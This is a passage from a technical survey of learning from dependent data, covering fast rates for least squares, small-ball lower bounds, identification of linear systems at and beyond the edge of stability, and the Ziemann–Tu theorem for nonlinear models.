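One cannot treat the noise term as a sum of martingale differences straight away, because h depends on the whole trajectory, including the noise. The solution is to bound it for all possible errors at once. Doubling the basic inequality and subtracting Σh(X_t)² from both sides gives

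Σh(X_t)² ≤ sup over g of Σ[4W_t g(X_t) − g(X_t)²],

where g runs over all differences between a function in the class and f. Divided by T, the right side is what Ziemann and Tu call the martingale offset complexity. The idea of subtracting the square comes from work on online learning by Rakhlin and Sridharan.

The fast rate comes from the subtracted square. If we multiply a fixed function g by a small number b, the noise part of the sum is of order b√T and the subtracted part is of order b²T. Their difference is largest when b is of order 1/√T, where it is of order 1. Dividing by T gives an error of order 1/T, even though the average of W_t g(X_t) for a fixed g is of order 1/√T. In the scalar system the supremum is 4(ΣX_tW_t)²/ΣX_t², exactly four times the true squared error at the training inputs, so the doubling increases the bound by only a constant factor.

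For a class of N functions, the bound on this supremum takes only a few lines. Suppose that W_t, given the past and the current input, has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². Then for any fixed g,

E[exp(4λW_t g(X_t)) | past and X_t] ≤ exp(8λ²σ²g(X_t)²).

With λ = 1/(8σ²), the right side is exp(λg(X_t)²), which the subtracted square cancels exactly. Starting with the last time step and working backwards, one can remove the terms one by one, and the expected value of exp(λ Σ[4W_t g(X_t) − g(X_t)²]) is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds 8σ²log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. Allowing for all N functions replaces log(1/δ) by log(N/δ), so the average squared error at the training inputs is at most

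8σ² log(N/δ)/T.

There is no mixing coefficient in this bound or anywhere in its proof. The inputs could be independent, strongly correlated or all identical.

### Why a lower bound is enough

If the training inputs are all identical, a predictor can fit them well and still have a large error on fresh data. The analysis therefore needs a condition ensuring that a predictor with a large expected error also has a large error on the trajectory. Suppose a machine has two modes and switches between them with probability 1/10,000 at each step. The input is (1, 0) in one mode and (0, 1) in the other, so a linear model has one coefficient per mode. A trajectory of 1,000 steps stays in a single mode with probability about 0.90. When it does, any value of the other mode's coefficient fits the data equally well, even though half of all fresh data will come from that mode.

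Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, uses the term "version space" for the set of functions that agree with the best one at every training input. To keep wrong functions out of this set, and to keep them from getting close to it, one needs a lower bound of the form

(1/T) Σg(X_t)² ≥ c · (expected value of g² on fresh data)

for every difference g that is not already very small, with some constant c > 0. The average on the left may be far above its expected value without harming the argument. That only means the trajectory exposes the error of a wrong predictor more clearly than expected.

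Mendelson gives an example where the sample average of Z² can be far above its expected value but not far below it. Let |Z| be 2√N with probability 1/N² and 1 otherwise, and draw N independent copies. For N = 100, Z² equals 400 with probability 1 in 10,000, and its expected value is about 1.04. About 1% of samples contain such a draw, which raises the average to about 5, so an upper bound near the expected value fails for those samples. But the average is never below 1, so it always exceeds half its expected value.

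More generally, suppose |g(X)| is at least u with probability ε. Among N independent inputs, we expect about εN to satisfy this, and the probability that fewer than εN/2 do is exponentially small in N. The average of g² is therefore almost certainly at least εu²/2. Mendelson's "small-ball" condition requires such u and ε, with u measured relative to the typical size of g, for every difference g between functions in the class. It doesn't limit how large g(X) can get, so it can't give an upper bound on the average.

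A second way to prove the lower bound uses exponential moments. For any z ≥ 0 and λ > 0, exp(−λz) is at most 1 − λz + λ²z²/2. With z = g(X)², this inequality bounds the lower tail of the average using only the second and fourth moments of g. The upper tail would require bounding the expected value of exp(λz), which can be infinite even if both moments are finite.

Ziemann and Tu use an inequality by Paul-Marie Samson to extend this method to a single trajectory. The inequality multiplies the λ² term by a measure of dependence, which equals 1 for independent inputs and does not grow with T if φ(k) decays geometrically. They assume that the fourth moments of the functions are not too large relative to their second moments (hypercontractivity). The probability that the lower bound fails is then exponentially small in the ratio of T to the dependence measure. Mixing appears in their risk bound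 only through this failure probability.

### How mixing becomes a waiting time

A simplified theorem in the tutorial by Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues puts the two parts together. The data consist of T/k independent trajectories, each of length k, with arbitrary dependence among the inputs inside each one. For a class of N functions containing the true one, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

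16σ² (log N + log(2/δ))/T,

provided that T/k is at least 4κ²(log N + log(2/δ)). Here κ is the largest ratio of √E[g⁴] to E[g²] over the differences g. The constant 16 is twice the 8 from the noise term, because the lower bound holds with c = 1/2.

Suppose the class contains 1,000 linear functions, the inputs are Gaussian (so κ² = 3), σ² = 1 and δ = 0.05. The condition then requires 128 trajectories. If k = 50, that is 6,400 observations, compared with 128 if all the inputs are independent. Dependence therefore increases the amount of data needed before the bound applies, but it doesn't change the bound on the excess risk, which is 0.017 in both cases with 10,000 observations.

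The machine with two modes behaves the same way. After a million steps it has switched about 100 times, and the share of time spent in one mode is typically within 0.05 of one half. Shares of 45% and 55% give an excess risk of 2.02σ²/T, compared with 2σ²/T for equal shares.

Blocking can still be useful for proving the lower bound. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, point out that the interaction between the noise and the inputs dominates the error, while the lower bound usually contributes only a smaller term. The sample size lost to blocking therefore only lengthens the burn-in. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* applies blocking to the quadratic term for the same reason. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) combines a similar lower bound with the martingale offset complexity, for least squares with a regulariser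 that encodes physical knowledge.

Proofs that use two-sided concentration instead tend to give rates that depend on the mixing time. Ziemann and Tu report that Roy and colleagues had already extended Mendelson's approach to dependent data in 2021, but with two-sided bounds for both terms, so their rates degrade as mixing slows. Some of that loss is unavoidable because Roy and colleagues also allow misspecified models. But the same difficulty arises for correctly specified linear systems, where the tutorial's two-sided bound on the empirical covariance matrix becomes vacuous as the spectral radius approaches 1. Its lower bound depends on the relevant constants only logarithmically.

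The scalar system explains this difference. Given the present state, the expected square of the next state is a²X_t² + σ², which is at least σ² whatever the past. A slowly mixing system can stay far from zero for a long time, which can make an upper bound fail, but new noise keeps pushing it away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues turn this observation into a "block small-ball" condition, which doesn't require the process to mix.

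### Other losses

The proof uses the fact that squared loss splits exactly into a noise term and a square. For a general smooth loss ℓ, changing the prediction by h changes the loss by approximately

−ℓ′(W_t)h(X_t) + ½ℓ″(W_t)h(X_t)².

The cancellation across time now requires ℓ′(W_t) to have mean zero given the past. For squared loss, ℓ′(W_t) is 2W_t, so this is the martingale difference assumption. For absolute loss, ℓ′(W_t) is the sign of W_t, which can be predictable even when the noise has a conditional mean of zero, so the requirement can fail.

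Suppose the noise W_t has two regimes. In one it equals 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, and in the other it equals −3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. The conditional mean is zero in both regimes, but the noise is usually negative in the first and usually positive in the second. If the regimes are equally common and their correlation over k steps is 0.98^k, the sum of the signs has about 25 times the variance it would have if the signs were independent, whereas the variance of the sum of the W_t is not inflated.

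The quadratic part can also fail. Absolute loss has no curvature except at zero, so any lower bound must come from observations with residuals near zero. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) finds that, even with independent data, more general losses need an additional argument that strongly convex losses do not. Other losses, such as log loss, can share part of the mechanism. If a probability model is correct given the whole past, the derivative of its log loss at the true parameters also has conditional mean zero, but one still has to prove a suitable lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

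### Predictable residuals

If the model is not strongly realizable, the terms E[X_sW_sX_tW_t] can be nonzero. Suppose that in the regression Y_t = θX_t + W_t, the inputs and the noise are independent of each other, but each has correlation 0.9^k over k steps. The model contains the correct expected value of Y_t given X_t, but strong realizability fails because past noise helps predict W_t. The products X_tW_t then have correlation 0.81^k over k steps, and the variance of their sum is (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5, times what it would be without correlation.

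In the autoregressive system, predictable noise also changes the value that least squares converges to. If a = 0.9 and W_t equals 0.5W_{t−1} plus an independent shock, then X_t and W_t are correlated and the numerator ΣX_tW_t no longer has mean zero. The estimate converges to about 0.966 instead of 0.9. This is still the best coefficient for predicting the next state from the present one alone, but a predictor that also uses the previous state does better. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues say that arguably the strongest assumption in their nonlinear theorem is that the noise has mean zero given the past.

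### Inputs that do not vary enough

Finally, the lower bound needs inputs that vary in every direction in which the models can differ. Suppose an engineer wants to learn a and b in X_{t+1} = aX_t + bU_t + W_t, where a feedback controller always sets the control signal to U_t = −KX_t. For any number c, the coefficients a + Kc and b + c give exactly the same predictions on this data as a and b. The quadratic term for the difference between the two models is therefore zero however long the trajectory is, and a and b cannot be determined by least squares.

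Not knowing the individual coefficients does not affect predictions while the same controller is running, because fresh data contain the same relation between X_t and U_t. The excess risk can therefore fall as σ²/T. If the engineer then changes K, errors in the coefficients affect every prediction, and more data from the old controller would not have reduced them. Adding a small independent random signal to U_t during training lets least squares estimate the coefficients separately, because U_t is then no longer determined by the state alone.

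## Does the rate survive at and beyond the edge of stability?

In a linear system X_{t+1} = AX_t + W_t, the effects of all shocks fade only if the spectral radius of A is below one. At exactly one, the edge of stability, some effects never fade, and above one some grow. A bound proportional to the mixing time is useless in both cases, yet the error in estimating A often falls faster than it does in stable systems.

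Simchowitz and colleagues analyse a d-dimensional system that starts at zero and has independent Gaussian shocks with covariance σ²I. They measure the error of the least-squares estimate Â by the operator norm ‖Â − A‖, which is the largest error that using Â instead of A can cause when predicting the next state from a state of length one. The norm is not squared, so the usual rate for independent data is 1/√T.

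### How far the noise spreads the state

Writing the state in terms of past shocks gives X_t = W_{t−1} + AW_{t−2} + … + A^{t−1}W_0. Its covariance is therefore σ²Γ_t, where

Γ_t = I + AAᵀ + A²(A²)ᵀ + … + A^{t−1}(A^{t−1})ᵀ

is the controllability Gramian. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian, λ_min(Γ_t), is the variance of the state (in units of σ²) in the direction that the noise excites least. It is always at least 1, because the sum starts with the identity matrix.

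For a scalar system, Γ_t is 1 + a² + … + a^{2(t−1)}. At t = 100 it equals 1.33 for a = 0.5, 5.26 for a = 0.9, 100 for a = 1 and about 900 million for a = 1.1.

Old shocks linger in the state, which both slows mixing and enlarges the Gramian. The same effect made the scalar coefficient easier to estimate as *a* approached 1.

### The error bound

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers every A with spectral radius at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

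‖Â − A‖ ≤ C · √[(d log(d/δ) + log det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹)) / (T λ_min(Γ_k))]

for any block length k such that T/k ≥ c(d log(d/δ) + log det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹)). Here C and c are universal constants. The noise variance cancels, as it did in the scalar calculation.

More noise builds up over a longer block, so λ_min(Γ_k) is larger, but the trajectory must still contain enough blocks. In a stable system, Γ_k approaches a limit Γ_∞ as k grows, so the error for long trajectories is of order √(d log(d/δ)/(T λ_min(Γ_∞))).

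If A is a rotation, shocks never fade and Γ_k = kI. The largest permitted k is about T/(d log(d/δ)). Substituting this into the bound gives an error of order d log(d/δ)/T, which is a faster rate than for any stable system.

Even k = 1 is enough for consistency. Because Γ_1 = I and log det(Γ_T) grows only logarithmically with T, the error tends to zero for every matrix A with spectral radius at most one. The trajectory may need to be longer if A contains long chains of coordinates that feed one another at an eigenvalue of size one, because such chains increase det(Γ_T).

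### The proof

In the scalar case, the error is the product of two factors:

â − a = [ΣX_tW_t / √(ΣX_t²)] · [1 / √(ΣX_t²)].

The bracket containing the noise is typically of order σ, however large the states are, so the error is small if ΣX_t² is large. In d dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of ΣX_tX_tᵀ replaces ΣX_t².

**A lower bound on the sample covariance.** Fix a direction w and let Z_t be the component of X_t along w. The process Z satisfies the block martingale small-ball condition with parameters (k, ν, p) if, whatever happened up to time j,

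(1/k) Σ P(|Z_{j+i}| ≥ ν | past up to j) ≥ p, with i running from 1 to k.

This condition adapts Mendelson's small-ball condition to a trajectory. It requires only that the state be away from zero often enough during the next k steps. The state can otherwise depend on the past in any way.

For a linear system, the component Z_{j+i} given X_j is Gaussian with variance σ²wᵀΓ_i w. A Gaussian variable is at least one standard deviation away from zero with probability at least 0.3, whatever its mean. In the second half of the block, the variance is at least σ²wᵀΓ_{k/2}w, so the condition holds with ν² equal to this bound and p = 0.3/2 = 3/20.

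Therefore, ΣZ_t² over one block is at least ν²pk/2 with probability at least p/2, regardless of the earlier blocks. Adding up the blocks shows that the sum over the trajectory is at least about ν²p²T/8, except with probability exp(−p²⌊T/k⌋/8). The proof does not discard any observations or replace blocks with independent copies.

**A bound on the noise.** Here W_t stands for one component of the noise. If ΣZ_t² is at most a fixed β, then ΣZ_tW_t exceeds α with probability at most exp(−α²/(2σ²β)). But ΣZ_t² is random, so Simchowitz and colleagues split its possible values into ranges and apply the inequality to each. If ΣZ_t² lies between β₋ and β₊, the normalised noise ΣZ_tW_t/√(ΣZ_t²) exceeds α with probability at most log(β₊/β₋) · exp(−α²/(6σ²)).

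This is a self-normalised martingale bound. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately would combine the largest plausible noise sum with the smallest plausible signal, giving a bound that gets worse as the system approaches the edge of stability.

The two inequalities hold for a fixed direction, but the proof needs them for all directions at once because the worst direction depends on the data. It therefore covers the sphere with a finite set of directions, chosen so that every direction is close to one in the set. This requires an upper bound on ΣX_tX_tᵀ, which Markov's inequality provides. The bound can be very loose because it affects only the logarithm of the number of directions, which is where the log-determinant in the theorem comes from.

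The constants are too large for practical confidence intervals. With p = 3/20, the lower bound needs more than 1,000 blocks to hold with 95% probability in a single direction. A separate analysis of scalar systems gives tighter bounds. For 10,000 observations, it guarantees that, with 95% probability, the error is below 0.020 at a = 0.9 and below 0.0059 at a = 1. But the actual 95% limits are about 0.0085 and 0.0008, respectively.

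### Three rates for one coefficient

The sum ΣX_t² is of order Tσ²/(1 − a²) in a stable scalar system, σ²T² at the edge, and σ²a^{2T} well beyond it. Dividing σ by the square root gives the three rates that Simchowitz and colleagues derive for the unsquared error:

- √((1 − |a|)/T) if |a| is below one by more than a multiple of 1/T;
- 1/T if |a| is within about 1/T of one;
- |a|^(−T) if |a| is larger.

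For Gaussian noise, large-sample approximations give the following values for the error that the estimate exceeds in 5% of runs:

| Coefficient | 100 observations | 400 observations |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| a = 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.0002 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Quadrupling the data halves the error when a = 0.5, quarters it when a = 1, and divides it by more than a trillion when a = 1.1.

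But the error has a heavier tail in the explosive case. At a = 1.1, the early shocks determine a random number z such that X_t is close to 1.1^t · z, and if z is near zero, the signal is weak throughout. The error is approximately (a² − 1)a^(−T) times the ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables. At T = 100, the median size of the error is 0.000015, but one run in a hundred has an error above 0.00097, about 64 times as large.

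Simchowitz and colleagues give a log(1/δ) dependence on the failure probability δ in all three regimes. Sarkar and Rakhlin (2018), in *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems*, prove that a 1/δ dependence is unavoidable in the explosive regime, up to a logarithmic factor.

### What other estimators could achieve

The accumulated signal that helps least squares also limits how accurate any other estimator can be. With Gaussian noise, if two scalar systems have coefficients that differ by 2ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of their trajectories is 2ε²ΣΓ_t. If this is small, no method can reliably tell the systems apart, so no estimator can have an error much below ε in both.

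The scalar lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues matches their rates for stable systems and at the edge of stability. In the explosive case it is weaker by a factor of √T, because it uses TΓ_T in place of the smaller ΣΓ_t. Sarkar and Rakhlin close this gap.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound for d-dimensional rotations scaled by a factor ρ. It matches the upper bound up to logarithms when 1 − ρ exceeds roughly d/T. When ρ is closer to 1, the lower bound is of order √d/T and the upper bound is of order d/T, again up to logarithms. They conjecture that d/T is the true rate for least squares.

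Even for stable systems, a bound can have the best possible worst-case rate and still be far too large for a particular system. Zhou and Tu (2026), in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*, compare earlier bounds with the error's limiting normal distribution. When 100 separate scalar processes with unit noise and coefficients √(1 − 1/i²) for i = 1, …, 100 are fitted as one system, the expected sum of squared errors over all 10,000 matrix entries is about 164/T, while the earlier bounds are of order 10,000/T. Zhou and Tu prove a bound for finite T that has the correct order for each stable system.

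The lower bounds also depend on the noise being Gaussian. If each shock is instead uniform between −1 and 1, every observation rules out all coefficients that would require a larger shock, and a few shocks near the limits can determine A very precisely. *System Identification Under Bounded Noise* (2025) proves that the best possible unsquared error for stable systems with bounded noise is of order 1/T, while the error of least squares remains at its usual order of 1/√T.

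### Two directions that grow together

Least squares can fail completely in an unstable system. Sarkar and Rakhlin's example is A = 1.1·I in two dimensions, two separate copies of the same explosive process. After the early steps, the coordinates are close to 1.1^t · z₁ and 1.1^t · z₂, where the early shocks largely determine z₁ and z₂. The trajectory therefore grows along a single line, while the combination z₂X_t⁽¹⁾ − z₁X_t⁽²⁾ stays small because the growth cancels.

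This combination breaks the martingale argument because its weights depend on later shocks as well as earlier ones. The dynamics multiply its value by 1.1 at every step, so it stays small only if later shocks counteract the growth. Its present value therefore helps predict future noise. As T grows, least squares gives the combination a coefficient of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, instead of 1.1, and the error in operator norm tends to about 0.19.

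The bound on the noise fails for the same reason. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of ΣX_tX_tᵀ is exponential in T, so its logarithm is of order T and cancels the T in the denominator of the error bound.

In Sarkar and Rakhlin's simulation with 1,000 steps, the estimates of an off-diagonal entry clustered around 0.55 and −0.55, although its true value is zero. Rounding probably exaggerated the error. Since 1.1^1000 is about 10⁴¹, ordinary floating-point arithmetic loses the small combination, and a solver that picks the smallest matrix consistent with the data returns off-diagonal entries of up to 0.55. The estimator would be inconsistent even without rounding, because it fits the coordinates jointly. Regressing each coordinate on its own past would recover 1.1 with an exponentially small error.

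Sarkar and Rakhlin prove that least squares remains consistent if A is "regular", meaning that each eigenvalue larger than one in absolute value has only one independent eigenvector. For example, the matrix with rows (1.1, 1) and (0, 1.1) is regular. The state's second coordinate is added to the first at each step, so the state's direction keeps changing enough to distinguish the effects of the two coordinates. In a regular system that mixes stable, marginal and explosive parts, the part estimated most slowly determines the overall rate. The error is of order 1/√T, up to logarithms, if any part is stable, and at most of order 1/T otherwise.

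### Noise that arrives through a chain

The Gramian's smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 only because new noise reaches every direction at every step. In *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) study systems where noise enters some coordinates only through others. In one of their examples, the third coordinate is pure noise, the second is β times the previous value of the third, and the first is new noise plus α times the previous value of the second.

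Estimating α requires variation in the second coordinate, whose standard deviation is β if the noise has unit variance. The standard error of the estimate is therefore 1/(β√T). With β = 0.01 and 10,000 observations, the standard error is 1, which is too large for most purposes. The error still falls as 1/√T for any fixed β, but the constant 1/β grows without limit as β approaches zero.

In longer chains, the signal can shrink at every link. Tsiamis and Pappas construct a class of d-dimensional systems for which, at some accuracy ε and failure probability δ, every algorithm needs at least

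4^(d−3) · log(1/δ)/(3ε²)

observations in the worst case. At d = 13, the factor 4^(d−3) is already about a million. This happens even though the systems in the class stay at least 8/(d + 1) away from any system in which noise cannot reach every direction.

The controllability index is the number of steps that noise or control inputs need to reach every direction of the state. It is 1 if they excite every direction directly. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the number of observations least squares needs is at most exponential in this index, provided the system stays far enough from an uncontrollable one. In their simulations with a chain whose eigenvalues are all 0.5, the number of observations needed appeared to grow exponentially with dimension when the index was half the dimension. When they added inputs to reduce the index to 2, the number grew much more slowly. *Learning to Control Linear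 Systems can be Hard* (2022) extends the exponential upper bound to learning a controller that stabilises the system.

### Parameter error and prediction error

A large error in A can have little effect on predictions. In the three-coordinate example, an error in α is multiplied by the tiny second coordinate before it affects the predicted next state. The resulting excess risk is about 1/T whatever the value of β. Tsiamis and Pappas measure difficulty by the error in A, so their lower bound doesn't show that prediction is equally hard.

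The 1/T rate can survive even when states grow, but with a larger constant. For a random walk, the squared error in the coefficient falls as 1/T², while the average squared state on a new trajectory of the same length is about σ²T/2. Their product gives an excess risk of order 1/T. In the limit, T(â − 1) has a mean square of about 13.3, so the excess risk is about 6.6σ²/T, compared with σ²/T for a stable system.

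The loss can be larger in higher dimensions. Tu and colleagues consider diagonalisable systems with spectral radius at most one and a test trajectory of length T′. Up to logarithms, the worst-case excess risk after training on a single trajectory of length T is of order

(d/T) · max(dT′/T, 1).

If the test trajectory is as long as the training trajectory, this is d times the rate for independent examples. The worst-case risk matches the independent rate only if the test trajectory is no longer than about T/d. A test trajectory ten times as long as the training trajectory increases the risk by another factor of ten, because the states keep growing.

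In an explosive system, a longer trajectory may not improve the next prediction at all. With a = 1.1 and 100 observations, the typical coefficient error is only 0.000015, but the last state is typically about 30,000σ, so the next prediction is off by about 0.46σ. A longer trajectory shrinks the coefficient error and enlarges the last state by the same factor. The expected excess squared error for the next step of the training trajectory therefore stays at about (a² − 1)σ², or 0.21σ², however large T is.

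This happens because the last few states dominate ΣX_t². The square of the newest state is always about 0.21 times the sum of all earlier squares, so the estimate never averages over many observations of comparable size. Whether this matters depends on the application. An error of 0.46σ is negligible relative to a state of 30,000σ, but it adds about a fifth to the unavoidable squared error of σ².

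### Large symmetric systems

Least squares on a d-dimensional system needs at least d observations for a unique solution. Vu, Lokhov and Vuffray (2025), in *Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations*, show that a different estimator can recover every entry of A to a fixed accuracy from a number of observations proportional to log d. They assume that A is symmetric, the system is stable and the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

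Their estimator uses covariances at different lags. When A is symmetric, the stationary covariance Σ equals σ²(I − A²)⁻¹. The average of X_tX_{t+1}ᵀ converges to ΣA and the average of X_tX_{t+3}ᵀ converges to ΣA³, so the difference between the two averages converges to σ²A. This avoids inverting a d × d sample covariance matrix.

Vu and colleagues bound the largest error in any entry of σ²A by a term of order σ²√(log(d/δ)/T)/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the spectral radius. Unlike the least-squares error, this bound gets worse near the edge of stability. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of observations needed to keep the bound the same by 625. They leave marginally stable and non-symmetric systems to future work.

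Few observations are enough because estimating each entry accurately is a weaker goal than predicting accurately. In a system with 10,000 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, an error of 0.01 in every entry of a row produces a prediction error as large as a typical coordinate. The result therefore doesn't contradict the independent-data benchmark for excess risk.

Vu and colleagues also simulated systems with 500 to 20,000 coordinates and recorded how long a trajectory had to be for every entry's error to fall below 0.25. On sparse networks, the required length grew logarithmically with the number of coordinates, both for their method and for least squares with a sparsity penalty. On a dense star-shaped network, it grew logarithmically only for their method. But the star is a weak test, because all but one of its nonzero entries are at most 0.032, so estimating those entries as zero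 would have met the threshold.

### Systems with long memory

The next state may also depend on states before the present one. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) extends sharp rates for stable and marginally stable systems to systems where the next state depends on several past states. In a fractional-order system, the next state depends on the entire history, with weights that decay as a power of the time elapsed. If the order is α = 0.5, for example, the next state is AX_t + 0.5X_t + 0.125X_{t−1} + 0.0625X_{t−2} + … plus noise. The weights decay more slowly when α is smaller.

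Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fractional-Order Dynamics from a Single Trajectory*, estimate both A and the order, which may differ between coordinates. For each coordinate, they fit the corresponding row of A by least squares at every order on a grid, then keep the order with the smallest squared error. If the grid spacing is on the scale of 1/√T, the unsquared errors in both the orders and A fall as 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

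Because the model includes the whole past, long memory does not remove the usual rate. With the correct order, the remaining noise cannot be predicted from the past. One part of the error in A follows the same kind of Gramian bound as in an ordinary linear system, and the other comes from error in the estimated order.

The theorem requires a form of stability, enough variation in the data, and a clear gap in expected loss between the true order and orders far from it. The sufficient trajectory length also grows as α_min^(−4), where α_min is the smallest order in the search range, so halving α_min multiplies that length by 16. In simulations with ten coordinates and orders between 0.01 and 0.2, Zhang and colleagues found that the error in the estimated orders fell only as T^(−0.25) between 100 and 400 steps. Between 3,200 and 25,600 steps it fell as T^(−0.43), closer to the predicted T^(−0.5).

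## Which nonlinear models keep the independent-data rate?

New noise spreads the state of a linear system, so an error in the matrix A eventually affects the fit. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear model classes, which can contain functions that differ from the true one only in a region the process rarely enters. A slowly mixing trajectory may stay out of that region for a long time. Ziemann and Tu prove that least squares still keeps the independent-data rate if the inputs aren't too dependent and no function in the class has its error concentrated in a rarely visited region.

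### The dependency matrix

Ziemann and Tu measure dependence with a matrix D that Samson introduced in 2000. It has one row and one column for each time step. For i < j its entry is

D_ij = √(2φ_ij),

where φ_ij is the mixing coefficient φ for the past up to time i and the future from time j onwards. The diagonal entries are 1, and the entries below the diagonal are 0. For a stationary process, φ_ij is essentially φ(j − i).

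The theorem depends on S, the square of D's operator norm. S is 1 when the inputs are independent and grows like T² when every input is a copy of the first. In the toy weather model, φ(k) is ½ · 0.9^k, so D's entries are 0.949^k and S approaches 1/(1 − 0.949)², or about 380. S is much larger than the mixing time of 7 days because it grows with the square of the time scale on which dependence fades.

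S may also grow with T, as long as it grows slowly enough. If φ(k) decays like k^(−a) with a between 1 and 2, a row of D sums to about T^(1−a/2), so S grows like T^(2−a). It therefore grows more slowly than T when φ(k) decays faster than 1/k. (Ziemann and Tu pair S ≤ T^b with a decay of 1/k^(1−b), but because the entries of D are square roots, the decay has to be 1/k^(2−b).)

### Trajectory hypercontractivity

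The condition on the class concerns the differences g between its functions and the true one. The class is trajectory hypercontractive with constants C > 0 and α between 1 and 2 if every such g satisfies

(1/T) Σ E[g(X_t)⁴] ≤ C · ((1/T) Σ E[g(X_t)²])^α.

When α = 2, scaling g by a constant multiplies both sides by the same factor, so the condition restricts only the shape of g. Linear functions of stationary Gaussian inputs satisfy it with C = 3. A function that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has second and fourth moments both equal to p, so it needs C ≥ 1/p. When α = 1, the condition holds for every class bounded by B, with C = B², because g⁴ ≤ B²g².

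Because the moments are averages over the trajectory, C also depends on how the state grows. For a random walk that starts at zero with unit Gaussian steps, the average second moment is about T/2 and the average fourth moment is about T², so C = 4 is enough. S is the only reason the theorem doesn't cover random walks. In an explosive system, the last few states dominate both averages, so C grows in proportion to T.

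### The theorem and its three terms

Suppose that the differences g are bounded by B, and that shrinking any of them towards zero gives another function in the set. Fix a radius r > 0. Let N(r) be the number of functions needed to approximate every g of root-mean-square size r to within r/√8 at every input. If these N(r) functions are hypercontractive, then

E[excess risk] ≤ 8E[M_T] + r² + B² · N(r) · exp(−T r^(4−2α)/(8CS)).

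Here M_T is the martingale offset complexity, which comes from the basic inequality of least squares. Only the exponential term depends on mixing. The proof explains why:

1. Take one function g of size r. By Samson's inequality, its average square on the training inputs is below half its expected value with probability at most exp(−T r^(4−2α)/(8CS)).
2. Add up these probabilities over the N(r) functions and allow for the approximation error. If none of them fails, every g of size r or larger has an average square on the training inputs of at least one eighth of its expected value.
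3. The excess risk of the fitted function is then either below r² or at most eight times its average squared error on the training inputs, which is at most M_T.
4. If step 2 fails, the excess risk is still at most B², which the bound multiplies by the probability of failure.

For example, suppose a household's daily energy use depends on whether the day is wet or dry, plus independent noise with variance 1. The model has one free value for each kind of day. In the toy weather model, C = 2 and α = 2, and N(r) is at most 13 for every r, so we can choose r small enough to make r² negligible. With B = 1, the exponential term is 13 · exp(−T/6,080), which is 0.0035 for 50,000 days and 0.0000009 for 100,000 days.

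The complexity term is at most 64/T, or 0.00064 for 100,000 days. The actual excess risk is about 2/T, or 0.00002, the same as for independent days. The bound is therefore about 32 times the actual risk, and long wet and dry spells don't increase that factor. This is the second of the three claims about the rate, that the leading term is free of the mixing time up to a fixed numerical factor.

### How much dependence each class allows

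Reducing r lowers the radius term but usually increases N(r), because a finer approximation needs more functions. Ziemann and Tu set r² slightly below the order of the complexity term, then require T to be large enough to make the exponential term even smaller.

Whether a nonlinear model keeps the independent-data rate depends on the size of the function class. Suppose the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within ε everywhere grows like (1/ε)^q, where q is called the entropy exponent. For functions of d variables with β derivatives, q = d/β. Approximating to within ε contributes about ε² to the error, and choosing among the approximating functions contributes about σ²ε^(−q)/T. The two contributions balance when ε is about T^(−1/(2+q)), which gives an error of order T^(−2/(2+q)). For q < 2, a refinement of this argument that uses approximations at many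 scales bounds M_T at the same rate, and S doesn't appear in the bound.

At this radius, log N(r) is about T^(q/(2+q)). If α = 2, the exponential term is small only if T/S is larger than log N(r), so S must grow more slowly than T^(2/(2+q)). For parametric classes, log N(r) grows only like log(1/r), so S can grow like any power of T with exponent below 1.

| Class | Excess risk, up to logarithms | S must grow more slowly than | φ(k) must decay faster than |
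|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 1/T | T | 1/k |
| q = 1/2 | T^(−4/5) | T^(4/5) | k^(−6/5) |
| q = 1 | T^(−2/3) | T^(2/3) | k^(−4/3) |
| q = 3/2 | T^(−4/7) | T^(4/7) | k^(−10/7) |

Richer function classes require weaker dependence because the errors of more functions must be detectable from the same trajectory. All of these conditions are still much weaker than geometric mixing.

If α is below 2, the exponent contains the extra factor r^(4−2α), which makes small functions harder to detect. For parametric classes with constant C, S must grow more slowly than T^(α−1), which is √T for α = 1.5. If C increases as r shrinks, S must grow even more slowly.

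At α = 1, the exponent is Tr²/(8B²S). It exceeds log N(r) only if r² is at least of order (S/T)^(2/(2+q)), so the radius term now has the same rate in T as the complexity term, multiplied by a power of S. This amounts to replacing T by T/S, and only the first claim survives: the exponent in T is right, but the constant grows with dependence. (The appendix by Ziemann and Tu prints a larger factor, S^(2/q), but a better choice of radius gives S^(2/(2+q)).)

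### Why boundedness alone is not enough

The loss at α = 1 is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the inputs come from the earlier sticky process, which usually repeats its previous value and otherwise draws a new one uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise is new at every step. Each function in the class equals a constant b between 0 and 1 on one of the intervals [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4], [0, 1/8] and so on, and zero elsewhere.

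A trajectory of 100,000 steps contains only about 1,980 separate draws. If the true function equals 1 on [0, 1/2048] and zero elsewhere, the trajectory misses this interval with probability 0.38. Least squares then has no data showing that the function is nonzero there, and its excess risk is about 1/2048. Averaged over all trajectories, these misses add about 0.00019 to the excess risk. With 100,000 independent inputs, the most damaging interval is [0, 1/131072], and misses add about 0.0000036.

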